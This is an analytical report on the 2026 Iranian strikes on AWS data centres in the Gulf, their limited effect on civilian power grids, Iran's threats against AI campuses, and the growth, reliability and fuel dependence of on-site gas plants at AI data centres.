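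Some of the power was shut off deliberately after the strikes. Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026) reports that the fire department shut off both the power to the burning site and its generators. Kalia and Soni, writing for Reuters, report that the authorities eventually cut power to two clusters of Amazon's data centers. Generators kept data centers running in London and Spain because the power failed outside the sites, but they are little use when the building itself is on fire and the fire crew needs every circuit off.

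AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, so that one can take over if another fails (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones and one zone in Bahrain.

Amazon repeatedly lengthened its repair estimates. It first expected the Bahrain zone to take "many hours" to recover, then at least a day. By late April, it expected repairs in Bahrain and the UAE to take several months. Bahrain had meanwhile lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, Amazon gave up on recovering any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE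 zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The data center outage had by then lasted six and a half months, whereas Spain restored power nationwide in 16 hours after its 2025 blackout. An attacker who wants to keep computing offline for a long time therefore gains much more from damaging the data center than from blacking out the surrounding city.

### Did homes lose electricity?

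No utility or major news outlet appears to have reported that homes lost power because of these strikes. Abu Dhabi's utility, TAQA, said on March 4 that generation, transmission and distribution were running "without interruption", according to Emirates 24/7's *TAQA confirms operations across its UAE entities remain normal* (2026). EtihadWE, which supplies the UAE's northern emirates, reported normal service a day later, according to Aletihad's *EtihadWE affirms operations continue normally amid regional developments* (2026).

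These statements are helpful but not conclusive. A utility has good reason to sound calm in a war. Dubai's utility, DEWA, does not seem to have published a similar statement. Officials can also offer reassurance after a real blackout, as Iran's deputy energy minister did on March 30 when he called the grid stable a day after parts of Tehran had lost power.

The surviving data centers provide more independent evidence about the grid. One zone in the UAE kept operating normally after the strikes, apart from some software that relied on the damaged zones. The cloud region in Bahrain, a small island, stayed available until April. Both were within 100 kilometers of the damage. Generators might have powered them for a day or two, but probably not for weeks, so the grids around them must have been working. Journalists also reported the failure of a single bank's app, so they would be unlikely to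 have missed a blackout in a large Gulf city.

This fits what happened in Virginia, where the grid stayed up after losing far more data center demand. But it was an easy test for the grid. Although Amazon does not publish how much electricity the three sites used, cloud data centers typically draw tens of megawatts, so the loss was probably a small fraction of the demand the grid would lose if a gigawatt AI campus went offline. Early March is also mild in the Gulf, so the grid was not under the strain of summer air conditioning.

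Other attacks were under way at the same time. By March 2, strikes and falling debris had damaged airports, a major port, hotels and residential areas in the UAE, according to MEED's *UAE air defences repel Iranian attacks* (2026). If a neighborhood had lost power that weekend, it would have been difficult to tell whether the strikes on data centers had contributed.

Elsewhere in the war, attacks damaged the electricity system itself. On March 29, US and Israeli strikes on Iran's electricity infrastructure caused outages in parts of Tehran and neighboring Alborz, which the government described as resolved the next day, according to Bernama's *IRAN SAYS POWER GRID STABLE AFTER OUTAGES LINKED TO STRIKES* (2026). In Kuwait, falling shrapnel damaged 22 overhead transmission lines, 20 of which crews had repaired by the end of March. The ministry described power and water services as stable throughout,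 according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Power and Water Systems Stable Despite Damage from Falling Shrapnel* (2026). Kuwait's grid presumably had enough spare routes to keep supplying customers, and the damage may have come a few lines at a time. Among these attacks, only those that damaged shared grid equipment clearly cut power to households, and not all of them did.

### Banking, payments and lost data

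Civilians did suffer from the loss of computing. Kahn lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services that failed. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, according to The Stack. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds ride-hailing and reports that the disruption lasted more than 24 hours. Losing a banking app for a day, a nuisance for most people in peacetime, could be much worse for someone trying to buy food or leave the country while missiles are falling, particularly where many people rarely carry cash.

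Nobody seems to have counted the people affected by the data center strikes or estimated their losses. UAE authorities reported three deaths and 58 minor injuries from all attacks up to March 2, but no published account links any of these casualties to the data centers. Chan describes the disruption as localized and limited, unlike earlier AWS failures in which a software fault spread around the world.

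Customers restored their services mainly by moving them to data centers in other regions. Amazon advised them to restore their systems from remote backups in another region, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media. To do this, a company started new machines there, loaded its backup onto them and redirected its users' traffic to them. Careem, a Dubai company whose app covers ride-hailing and other everyday services, moved overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

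A company could do this only if it had a copy of its data elsewhere or could still reach the original. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Many had relied on a second zone in the same region, which protects against a fire or a local power cut. These standard recovery plans failed when several drones struck on one day and two zones were lost at once.

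Customers in Bahrain had more warning, because the region did not fail completely until April. Amazon reports that most of them had moved by then. MongoDB, which runs databases for other businesses, told customers in September that it had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). It is not public how many customers permanently lost data, or whether the lost data included records that people depend on.

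This kind of harm depends largely on the type of computing. A cloud data center may run a bank, a hospital's records and a taxi app in the same building, so an outage there can stop all of them at once. A campus that only trains AI models has no outside users who would notice an outage within the hour. A site that runs finished models for the public falls in between, and an outage there does more harm as businesses and hospitals come to rely on those models. A private power plant would not have helped the bank customers in the UAE, because electricity was apparently not the problem.

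### Iran's reasons

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Iranian news agency Fars said the purpose of the Bahrain strike was to find out what part such centers play in the enemy's military and intelligence work.

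The Iranian claim is partly true, since the US military runs some of its computing on AWS. Kahn mentions reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. But there is no public evidence that any of this work took place in the three damaged buildings. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and it is unknown whether the strikes affected any military computing.

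The British defense think tank RUSI's commentary *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iran's intent in the Bahrain strike is less certain. Fars called it deliberate, but Amazon described a hit nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. That damage could have come from a drone that narrowly missed the data center or from one aimed at something next door.

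RUSI also thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites were doing military work. It suggests that Iran may instead have wanted to scare off foreign technology companies, which Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract, and to make ordinary people feel the war. Tech Newsday reports that one developer, Pure Data Centre Group, paused its planned investments in the region, which is some sign of the first effect. If Iran also wanted ordinary people to feel the war, the failure of banks and payments was part of its aim.

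Whether the strikes were lawful depends on the same missing information. The laws of war protect a data center that serves only civilians. One that also does military work can be a lawful target, but only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. RUSI points out that an attacker can rarely tell whether a data center does military work, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs. The companies can also move that work to other buildings, which reduces the military gain an attacker can expect from destroying one.

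### Data centers and power plants as paired targets

Three weeks after the strikes, the United States and Iran began threatening each other's electricity supplies. On March 21, President Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants unless it fully opened the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, within 48 hours, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, replied the next day. Rediff's *Iran threatens to strike US energy infra, IT systems* (2026) quotes him as promising to answer any attack on Iran's fuel and energy infrastructure with attacks on energy sites, information technology and desalination plants belonging to the United States and "the regime in the region", presumably Israel.

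On April 3, Zolfaghari extended the threat to AI campuses, releasing a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and several partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Iran threatened to attack the campus if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. In the statement accompanying the video, which Tom's Guide quotes, Iran again named power plants and communications technology together. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) puts the campus's planned size at 1 GW, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

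Iran explicitly threatened to respond to an American strike that blacked out Iranian cities by attacking both an AI campus and power plants. Wiring the campus separately from the civilian grid would do little to protect Gulf households in that case, because their power stations would also be targets.

It is harder to establish that Iran carried out the exchange it had threatened. The strikes that caused outages around Tehran came on March 29. Arab Times' *Kuwait Says Power and Water Systems Stable Despite Recent Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks had damaged two power stations and some desalination plants in Kuwait by April 4. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* mentions an alleged further strike on Amazon in Bahrain at about the same time. Amazon lost its second zone there that month and blamed the conflict for the damage,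 but did not describe what had happened. The order of events fits retaliation, but Iran had been attacking energy sites in the region since the war began, so it may well have hit these targets anyway.

These accounts include no attack on Stargate UAE. In May, a drone strike set fire to a generator near the UAE's Barakah nuclear power plant, and one reactor relied on emergency diesel generators until workers restored its outside power supply, according to UN Geneva (2026). The plant supplies the public grid, so the strike threatened civilian power without affecting any AI computing.

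The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but it collapsed within days, and Iran has since broadened its threats. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026) reports that the list of targets may also include the Gulf's energy infrastructure.

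Cook (2026) reports in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that Rezaei repeated the threat on November 30 and predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century". His prediction seems far-fetched. Stephen N R points out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Gulf air defenses have stopped many attacks and that the American AI industry does not depend only on the Middle East.

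The stated reason for attacking data centers changed between March, when the IRGC cited Amazon's help to the US military, and November, when Rezaei cited American families' investments and wealth. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, his threat covered data centers still under construction. Destroying one of those could kill the people building it, but it would cut off no bank customers and take almost no demand off the grid.

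## How much AI compute has its own power plant?

Destroying a data center that runs entirely on its own power plant would not reduce demand on the public grid, and the same is true of an unfinished data center. Few sites run entirely on their own plants yet. On-site plants probably supply between 5 and 11 percent of the power that AI computing uses worldwide, and most of the sites they serve either have a grid connection or expect to get one.

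### Plans and running plants

Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the data company Cleanview, identified 59 American data centers whose developers plan to build about 90 GW of their own generation. That is more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country, though only about 2 GW of the generation was running.

| Status, mid-2026 | Projects | Generating capacity |
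|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |

Elon Musk's xAI owned three-quarters of the running capacity, with 1,498 MW of gas turbines at its two Colossus sites near Memphis. Stargate Abilene had 360 MW, and a data center in Sterling, Virginia, run by the developer Vantage, had 132 MW.

To make the list, Thomas went through hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases. Air-quality permits were especially useful because they often give the model and capacity of each turbine. Satellite images then showed whether anyone was building. Developers can overstate their progress. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes Project Matador in Texas, which Fermi America, its developer, lists on its website as under construction. Satellite images showed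 no noticeable activity there for months, because Fermi had no tenant and could not raise the money without one.

The energy research firm BloombergNEF also found about 2 GW running, but its count was worldwide. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that the firm used permits, news reports and company announcements, and that in March it counted about 114 GW of planned capacity across 115 projects, almost 90 percent of them in the United States. It's reassuring that the two totals for running capacity agree, though the firms probably relied on many of the same permits.

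Totals for planned capacity are much less informative, because a company can announce a power plant without spending much. BloombergNEF's total for proposed gas plants had reached 181 GW by November, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an American environmental group, counted 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to data centers.

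The amount of capacity "under construction" also depends on how the term is defined. Thomas's 1,094 MW covers only power plants where construction had started. If a project counts once any part of the data center is being built, the total is about 7.8 GW, close to the 7.5 GW that BloombergNEF reported in March.

Operating capacity grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (Thomas, 2026) reported that it had nearly doubled since the June report, which implies just under 4 GW. One of the largest additions, a gas-engine plant at the Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, had started up with almost no press coverage. A month later, *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) cited newer Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction.

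The 4.9 GW figure may be too high. In Cleanview's own breakdown by manufacturer, the five leading makers have only 2.7 GW of equipment running. The fifth has about 0.7 GW running or under construction, and the makers below it presumably have less, so it would take at least four more to account for the other 2.2 GW. Perhaps the higher figure includes the full capacity of any plant that has started up, even if some of its turbines are not yet running. The true total in late 2026 is probably between 3 and 5 GW.

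### As a share of AI's power

Nobody seems to publish the share of AI's power that comes from on-site plants, but it can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Its report *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stargate Abilene was running 0.5 million of these on 0.6 GW, and at that rate the world's capacity would need 24 GW. This second estimate is probably too low, because Abilene's chips are newer and more efficient than average.

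Both figures are for the end of 2025, and demand has grown since. If it kept growing at 50 percent a year, the rate the IEA found for 2025, 30 GW would have become about 37 GW by mid-2026 and 43 GW by late November.

| Date | On-site generation running | Power for all AI computing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 2.0 GW | 24 to 37 GW | 5 to 8% |
| November 2026 | 2.7 to 4.9 GW | About 43 GW | 6 to 11% |

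These shares may still be too high, because power plants can deliver less than their full capacity. A site that makes its own electricity needs spare generators for when some break down. Stargate Frontier, in Texas, has a permit for 2,582 MW of gas engines, but Epoch AI expects the campus to draw about 2,000 MW. BloombergNEF found that the plants at Abilene and Colossus 1 had performance problems after they started up, according to Latitude Media. The shares could also be too low, because some of the chips in the 30 GW estimate were idle or still in boxes, and on-site plants outside the United States may have gone uncounted.

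The share is lower still when measured against all American data centers. Rabobank (2026) estimates their total capacity in 2025 at about 48 GW, and the 2 GW running in mid-2026 equals around 4 percent of that.

### The seven Stargate sites

Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, relies far more on its own power generation than AI computing in general does. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey covers Stargate's seven American sites.

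| Site | Planned demand | Power source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Frontier) | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid |

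The three sites that Epoch AI lists as having only on-site power would draw 5.4 GW, or 56 percent of the total. But SoftBank's energy subsidiary plans to supply only "the majority" of the power at Milam County, so that site may need the grid too. If Milam County is not counted among the three, the share falls to 44 percent.

In April only Abilene was running, and it was using both sources. The others were under construction, except Lordstown, where Epoch AI saw little more than cleared land. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Frontier didn't get the permit for its full power plant until November 19. Its earlier permit, for 709 MW, would have covered less than half of what the campus needs.

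### How many will stay off the grid?

Developers plan to run at least four large projects without any grid connection. The biggest is GW Ranch, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says will be "walled off from the power grid" and use more electricity than Chicago. Cleanview identified Amazon as its developer, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* gives the capacity of Amazon's Texas plant as 7.5 GW. Thomas says Joule's campus in Utah and the Monarch campus in West Virginia will have no utility connection. In *US Grid Constraints*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid.

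| Plan | Project | On-site generation |
|---|---|---|
| Islanded | GW Ranch, Texas (Amazon) | 7.5 GW |
| Islanded | Joule, Utah | 4 GW ordered |
| Islanded | Monarch, West Virginia (Microsoft, Nscale) | 2 GW in its first phase |
| Islanded | New Albany, Ohio (Meta) | 400 MW |
| Islanded until the grid arrives | El Paso, Texas (Meta) | 366 MW |
| Islanded until the grid arrives, probably | Bowling Green, Ohio (Meta) | 350 MW |
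| Islanded until the grid arrives | Sterling, Virginia (Vantage) | 132 MW |
| Hybrid | Stargate Abilene, Texas | About 1 GW planned |
| Hybrid | Goodnight, Texas (Crusoe, for Google) | 933 MW |
| On-site power, later plans unclear | Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2.58 GW |
| On-site power, later plans unclear | Stargate Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW |
| On-site power, later plans unclear | Colossus 2, near Memphis (xAI) | Most of 1.5 GW shared with Colossus 1, or less |

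The four islanded projects add up to about 14 GW, or 11 percent of the 126.6 GW in Cleanview's live tracker. None was running in mid-2026. No published count covers every project, so the true total is probably higher. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think most sites with their own power will rely on it only until a grid connection is ready. BloombergNEF also expects most data centers to have grid connections.

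According to Grist, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, found that nearly half of the gas plants under construction in Texas will supply only data centers and will not connect to the regional grid. This is compatible with the earlier claim because a plant can start off the grid and connect years later. The generators at Meta's El Paso site will be disconnected from the grid for their first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek approval to connect them.

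It can be hard to tell which kind of site a company is building. The power plant for Meta's Bowling Green campus will be islanded, under a ten-year supply agreement. But Thomas noticed that the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Meta had told local politicians that it would pay for substations and transmission lines to serve it. Even the New Albany campus may draw on the grid. Meta has bought power for it from existing nuclear plants, and unless the deal is only an accounting arrangement, that electricity could reach the campus only through the grid.

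In July BloombergNEF counted only one completed off-grid site, Colossus 2. The Vantage site in Virginia arguably qualifies too, because it has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, though it plans to connect to the grid eventually. Together with Colossus 1, these sites had about 1.6 GW of generating capacity in mid-2026. Off-grid sites on this list therefore accounted for at most 4 to 7 percent of AI's power, and probably much less.

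Sites that connect to the grid later may well keep their gas plants. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that once built, these plants may be cheaper to keep running than to retire. Thomas expects the turbines at Abilene to become backup for the grid supply, in place of the diesel generators a traditional data center would have.

### What a hybrid site takes from the grid

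Hybrid sites differ greatly in how much they depend on the grid. Texas has begun to set the amount explicitly. Under rules that took effect on July 11, 2026, ERCOT gives each large site a withdrawal limit, which is the most it may draw from the grid regardless of its own generation. The most computing load it can run is then

L = W + G

where W is the withdrawal limit and G is the on-site generation available. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW site that may never draw more than 100 MW. It can start with 100 MW of computing and add more as each of its generators comes online.

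The limit also protects homes if the site's own plant fails. If a 1,000 MW campus lost its generators, a 100 MW limit would force it to shut down most of its computers, when it could otherwise suddenly try to draw all 1,000 MW from the grid. If an attack destroyed the data hall, the grid would lose at most 100 MW of demand, well within what ERCOT considers safe. But these sites can sell surplus electricity, so destroying the power plant could reduce the grid's supply.

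Other Texas sites take over part of the output of a power plant that already serves the public instead of building a new one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found about 2,885 MW of such projects, including two of 400 and 760 MW beside existing gas plants. Saying that these data centers have their own power plants is misleading, since other customers could previously buy every megawatt they take.

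### Why companies build their own plants

Data centers build their own power plants mainly because it is faster than waiting for a grid connection. In northern Virginia, a new data center can wait up to seven years to connect. AEP Ohio, a utility in central Ohio, refused new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. In Texas, large customers waiting to connect had requested 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025, though many of those requests will never become projects.

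Utilities may also miss the dates they promise. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029, because the transformers and circuit breakers will not arrive in time. The utility often pays no penalty. A developer with its own plant has more control over the schedule.

A long delay can cost an AI data center far more than generating equipment. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so a two-year delay to a 500 MW site would cost $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, ordered 1.21 GW of turbines from the aircraft company Boom Supersonic for $1.25 billion, or about $1 million a megawatt. That price equals about five weeks of revenue, but it excludes installation, fuel and the data center itself.

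Colossus showed other companies that on-site power could work. xAI began bringing in gas generators on trailers in June 2024 and had the first chips running by early September. Thomas estimates that the same data center would not have opened until 2031 if it had waited for a grid connection in Virginia. About 92 percent of the on-site capacity in the June report has been announced since the start of 2025.

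AI companies have also become more willing to accept interruptions. On-site power is hard to make as reliable as the grid, which can draw on hundreds of plants when one fails. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of the AI data centers that Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and aim for only 99 percent availability, which allows more than three and a half days of outage a year. Backup generators would cost about $1 million a megawatt. Microsoft also chose to do without them near Atlanta. At an islanded site with the same design, computing would stop whenever the power plant did.

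Thomas suggests that a 2025 Texas law allowing utilities to disconnect large customers during shortages made on-site power more attractive to developers there. If so, a law that protects homes in an emergency also encourages data centers to stay off the grid, where utilities can't disconnect them.

### What has held them up

Permits have been a common cause of delay. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant at its Vineland data center. It had agreed to deliver $17.4 billion of computing to Microsoft in nine stages, seven of which depended on that plant. Krawczyk reports in *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its allies have sued over Colossus 2, alleging that xAI ran turbines there without the required permits.

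Texas, which has more planned on-site generation than any other state, stopped issuing permits for data center gas plants for about two months in the autumn. It resumed in mid-November and approved about 5 GW within days, bringing its total to around 26 GW. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on another pause but has said she can't stop projects that already have permits, so developers have a strong incentive to get theirs before she takes office on January 19.

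A power plant also needs fuel. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply Stargate Jupiter's 2.45 GW plant, and Thomas thinks the project will probably miss its 2027 target. Partly because residents objected to the pollution, the developers had separately replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

Equipment is also scarce. Buyers of the large, efficient turbines that utilities prefer may have to wait until the early 2030s, and only one project in Thomas's survey planned to use them. The rest are turning to smaller machines, including truck-mounted generators, engines from old Boeing 747s and, in one case, equipment from a company that usually powers cruise ships. In May Musk bought a company with more than a gigawatt of mobile generators. Small machines make an islanded site less vulnerable to breakdowns, because a site with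 twenty 20 MW turbines loses only 5 percent of its power if one fails, while a site with a single 400 MW turbine would lose all its power. But skilled workers to install and run so many machines are in short supply.

In June, Thomas expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. If 4.9 GW was running by November, the industry had almost reached the bottom of the 2027 range more than a year early. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predict that on-site plants will power well over half of the American data centers that open from 2028 onward. That seems possible, but many of those data centers could still end up with a grid connection.

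### Ireland's rule

Ireland now requires new data centers to bring their own generation, but it designed the rule to keep them connected to the grid. Under a December 2025 policy from the CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, a new data center must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power it may draw. That equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so it supplies the country as well as the data center.

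The requirements depend on the site's size. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, a site of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, roughly 10 MW, has to give its generator a separate meter and its own grid connection. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA can put the generator behind the data center's connection, and smaller sites need no generator. The capacity is "de-rated", meaning planners count only what a plant can reliably deliver. If they counted 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity, for example, a 100 MW data center would need a 125 MW plant. The data center can't start up or increase its demand until the matching generation is in the market.

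This arrangement does little to separate the data center from the civilian grid in the first seconds after an attack. If a strike destroyed a 100 MW data hall, the Irish grid would lose 100 MW of demand, just as it would if the site had no generator. Afterward, homes could have more power available than before, because the plant would no longer have to supply the data hall. If the strike also disabled the plant, the lost supply and lost demand would roughly cancel out, as long as the plant had been generating about 100 MW.

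Data centers that comply are exempt from orders to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. This makes some sense, because their generators should make shortages rarer. If a generator proves unreliable, the grid operator can lower how much power its data center may draw. But the exemption also means that in a severe shortage, Irish grid operators could have to cut off some homes while a compliant data center stays on.

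The policy covers only new applications, so Irish data centers that already operate don't have to add generation. Applications made before the decision appear to follow older rules from 2021. BloombergNEF expects the policy to encourage investment in gas plants, although developers must also match at least 80 percent of their annual demand with new renewable electricity within six years of starting up.

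## Does an on-site gas plant cut the tie to the cities?

An on-site gas plant can end a data center's electrical connection to a city, but the two usually still share a fuel supply. The pipelines that feed the site's generators often also feed homes and public power stations, and parts of the gas system need grid electricity to work. Without a grid connection, the site must also hold its own frequency steady, make up for broken equipment and restart after a failure, which the grid would otherwise do.

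### Holding the frequency

When the chips in a training run pause to exchange results or save a checkpoint, the site's demand can fall by a third in a fraction of a second and then jump back. These swings barely affect a large grid, but a site disconnected from the grid has only its own equipment to absorb them.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) simulates an islanded training site whose demand swings between 200 and 300 MW. Eight gas turbines of 40 MVA (roughly 40 MW) each have enough capacity to meet that demand, but in the simulation the frequency climbed as high as 61.5 Hz. That is about sixteen times the rise in Virginia in July 2026, when the grid lost 38 times as much demand. A gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 15 percent a minute, and the strain of constantly adjusting to the load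 shortens its life.

Batteries can respond in about a tenth of a second, but whether they help depends on the inverter, which converts their direct current to alternating current. A grid-following inverter matches the frequency set by other machines, so it follows the turbines' frequency swings. A grid-forming inverter sets the frequency itself, and the turbines adjust to it.

| Equipment for a 300 MW training site | Result in the simulation |
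|---|---|
| 8 turbines | Enough power, but frequency as high as 61.5 Hz |
| 10 turbines | Better frequency, still not recommended |
| 9 turbines, 50 MVA of grid-following batteries and solar | Large swings persist |
| 4 turbines, 200 MVA of grid-forming batteries and solar | Frequency and voltage within limits |
| 350 MVA of grid-forming batteries and solar, no turbines | Frequency between 59.9 and 60.25 Hz |

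The grid-forming inverters use a rule called droop control. In simplified form it is

f = f₀ − m(P − P₀)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, P is the battery's output, P₀ is its planned output, and m is how far the frequency moves for each extra megawatt. Suppose a 200 MW battery may lower the frequency by half a hertz at most. Then m is 0.0025 Hz per megawatt, and a sudden 100 MW swing moves the frequency by 0.25 Hz. The turbines respond to that small drop by slowly raising their output, which lets the battery return to its planned level.

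These simulations test stability over short periods, not whether the site has enough energy. Four turbines can supply about 160 MW at most, so batteries and solar panels would have to provide the other 140 MW whenever the load reached 300 MW. A site that trains models overnight would probably need more turbines than the recommended design includes.

Developers seem to have accepted that they need batteries. Thomas reports that the 350 MW gas plant for Meta's Bowling Green campus will have 339 MW of batteries, enough for about two hours at full output. Software can also limit how sharply the chips change their power use. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) proposes a way to check a workload before it runs, because several power swings in quick succession can combine to push the frequency out of its safe range.

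If an islanded site loses all power, it can't draw on the grid to restart. Gas turbines generally need electricity for their starter motors, pumps and controls before they can generate any. A restart without outside power, called a black start, therefore requires a charged battery or a machine that can start unaided. According to Thomas, some of Caterpillar's gas engines can start this way in under ten seconds. Operators would then add generators, cooling and computers in stages, since connecting everything at once could lower the frequency enough to shut the plant down again.

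### How many spare machines?

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes a 200 MW site with nine 30 MW turbines. Seven run at about 95 percent of capacity, an eighth starts if one of them fails, and the ninth is free for maintenance. The owner therefore buys 270 MW of turbine capacity to supply 200 MW.

A rough calculation gives the value of those spares. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes that a gas plant breaks down 2 percent of the time and needs planned maintenance another 7 percent. Its figures are for one large, efficient plant, so they may not fit small turbines exactly. If one of the nine turbines is always in maintenance, the site runs short when two or more of the other eight have broken down. If breakdowns are independent, the chance of that at any moment is

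1 − 0.98⁸ − 8 × 0.02 × 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.010

or about 90 hours a year. Even then, six working turbines could usually supply 180 MW. A tenth turbine would cut the shortfall to about five hours a year. A site with a single large plant would have no power at all for 175 hours a year because of breakdowns, or 788 hours counting maintenance.

Real designs may include more spare capacity. Socrates South, a plant for Meta in New Albany, Ohio, has 306 MW of generators to supply 200 MW. Its 30 generators are of four types, which Pandey and colleagues take as a sign that the builder prioritized speed over easy maintenance.

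### Following the gas

The calculation assumes that the turbines fail independently, but they all burn gas from the same pipe. If the pressure in that pipe falls too low, the spares stop along with the rest.

Small pipelines carry gas from wells to processing plants, which remove liquids and impurities. Compressors then push it through long pipelines to cities, factories and power stations. Many wells and processing plants, and some compressors, run on grid electricity, so gas-fired power stations depend partly on the grid for their fuel.

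AI campuses could become some of the largest customers on this network. A 1 GW campus with a 38 percent efficient gas plant burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly what a million American homes use on an average day. American developers have announced more than 100 GW of on-site generation. Much of it may never be built, but all of it together would burn about 20 billion cubic feet a day, around a fifth of national production.

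### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021 a severe cold spell made the gas and electricity systems of Texas fail together. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry, gives the sequence:

1. From about February 7, wells began to freeze and gas production fell.
2. Some power stations ran short of gas, while frozen equipment stopped others.
3. At 1:20 a.m. on February 15, ERCOT began ordering utilities to cut off customers, because the frequency was falling toward a level at which the whole grid could collapse.
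4. Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants. Most of those that the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers whose power utilities try to protect.
5. Gas production fell further, leaving power stations with even less fuel.

At the lowest point, Texas was producing 70 percent less gas than its January average. Loss of electricity caused 21.5 percent of the fall in production across the affected states, or 23.5 percent according to another passage of the inquiry. That share includes outages from power lines the storm brought down, and investigators could not determine how much was due to ERCOT's orders to cut power.

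This feedback made the crisis worse but did not start it. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 percent had them before ERCOT cut off any customers. Frozen equipment caused 44.2 percent of all power plant failures, and gas supply problems caused 27.3 percent. The fuel problems also harmed some civilians. The city of Denton lost its gas and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps.

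An islanded AI campus in Texas would probably have lost its fuel too, unless it had a better contract than most power stations had. Pipeline companies give priority to customers with firm contracts, who pay to reserve gas and space in the pipe. Only 29 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had firm contracts for both. A campus that can earn $10 million a year from each megawatt could easily afford both contracts.

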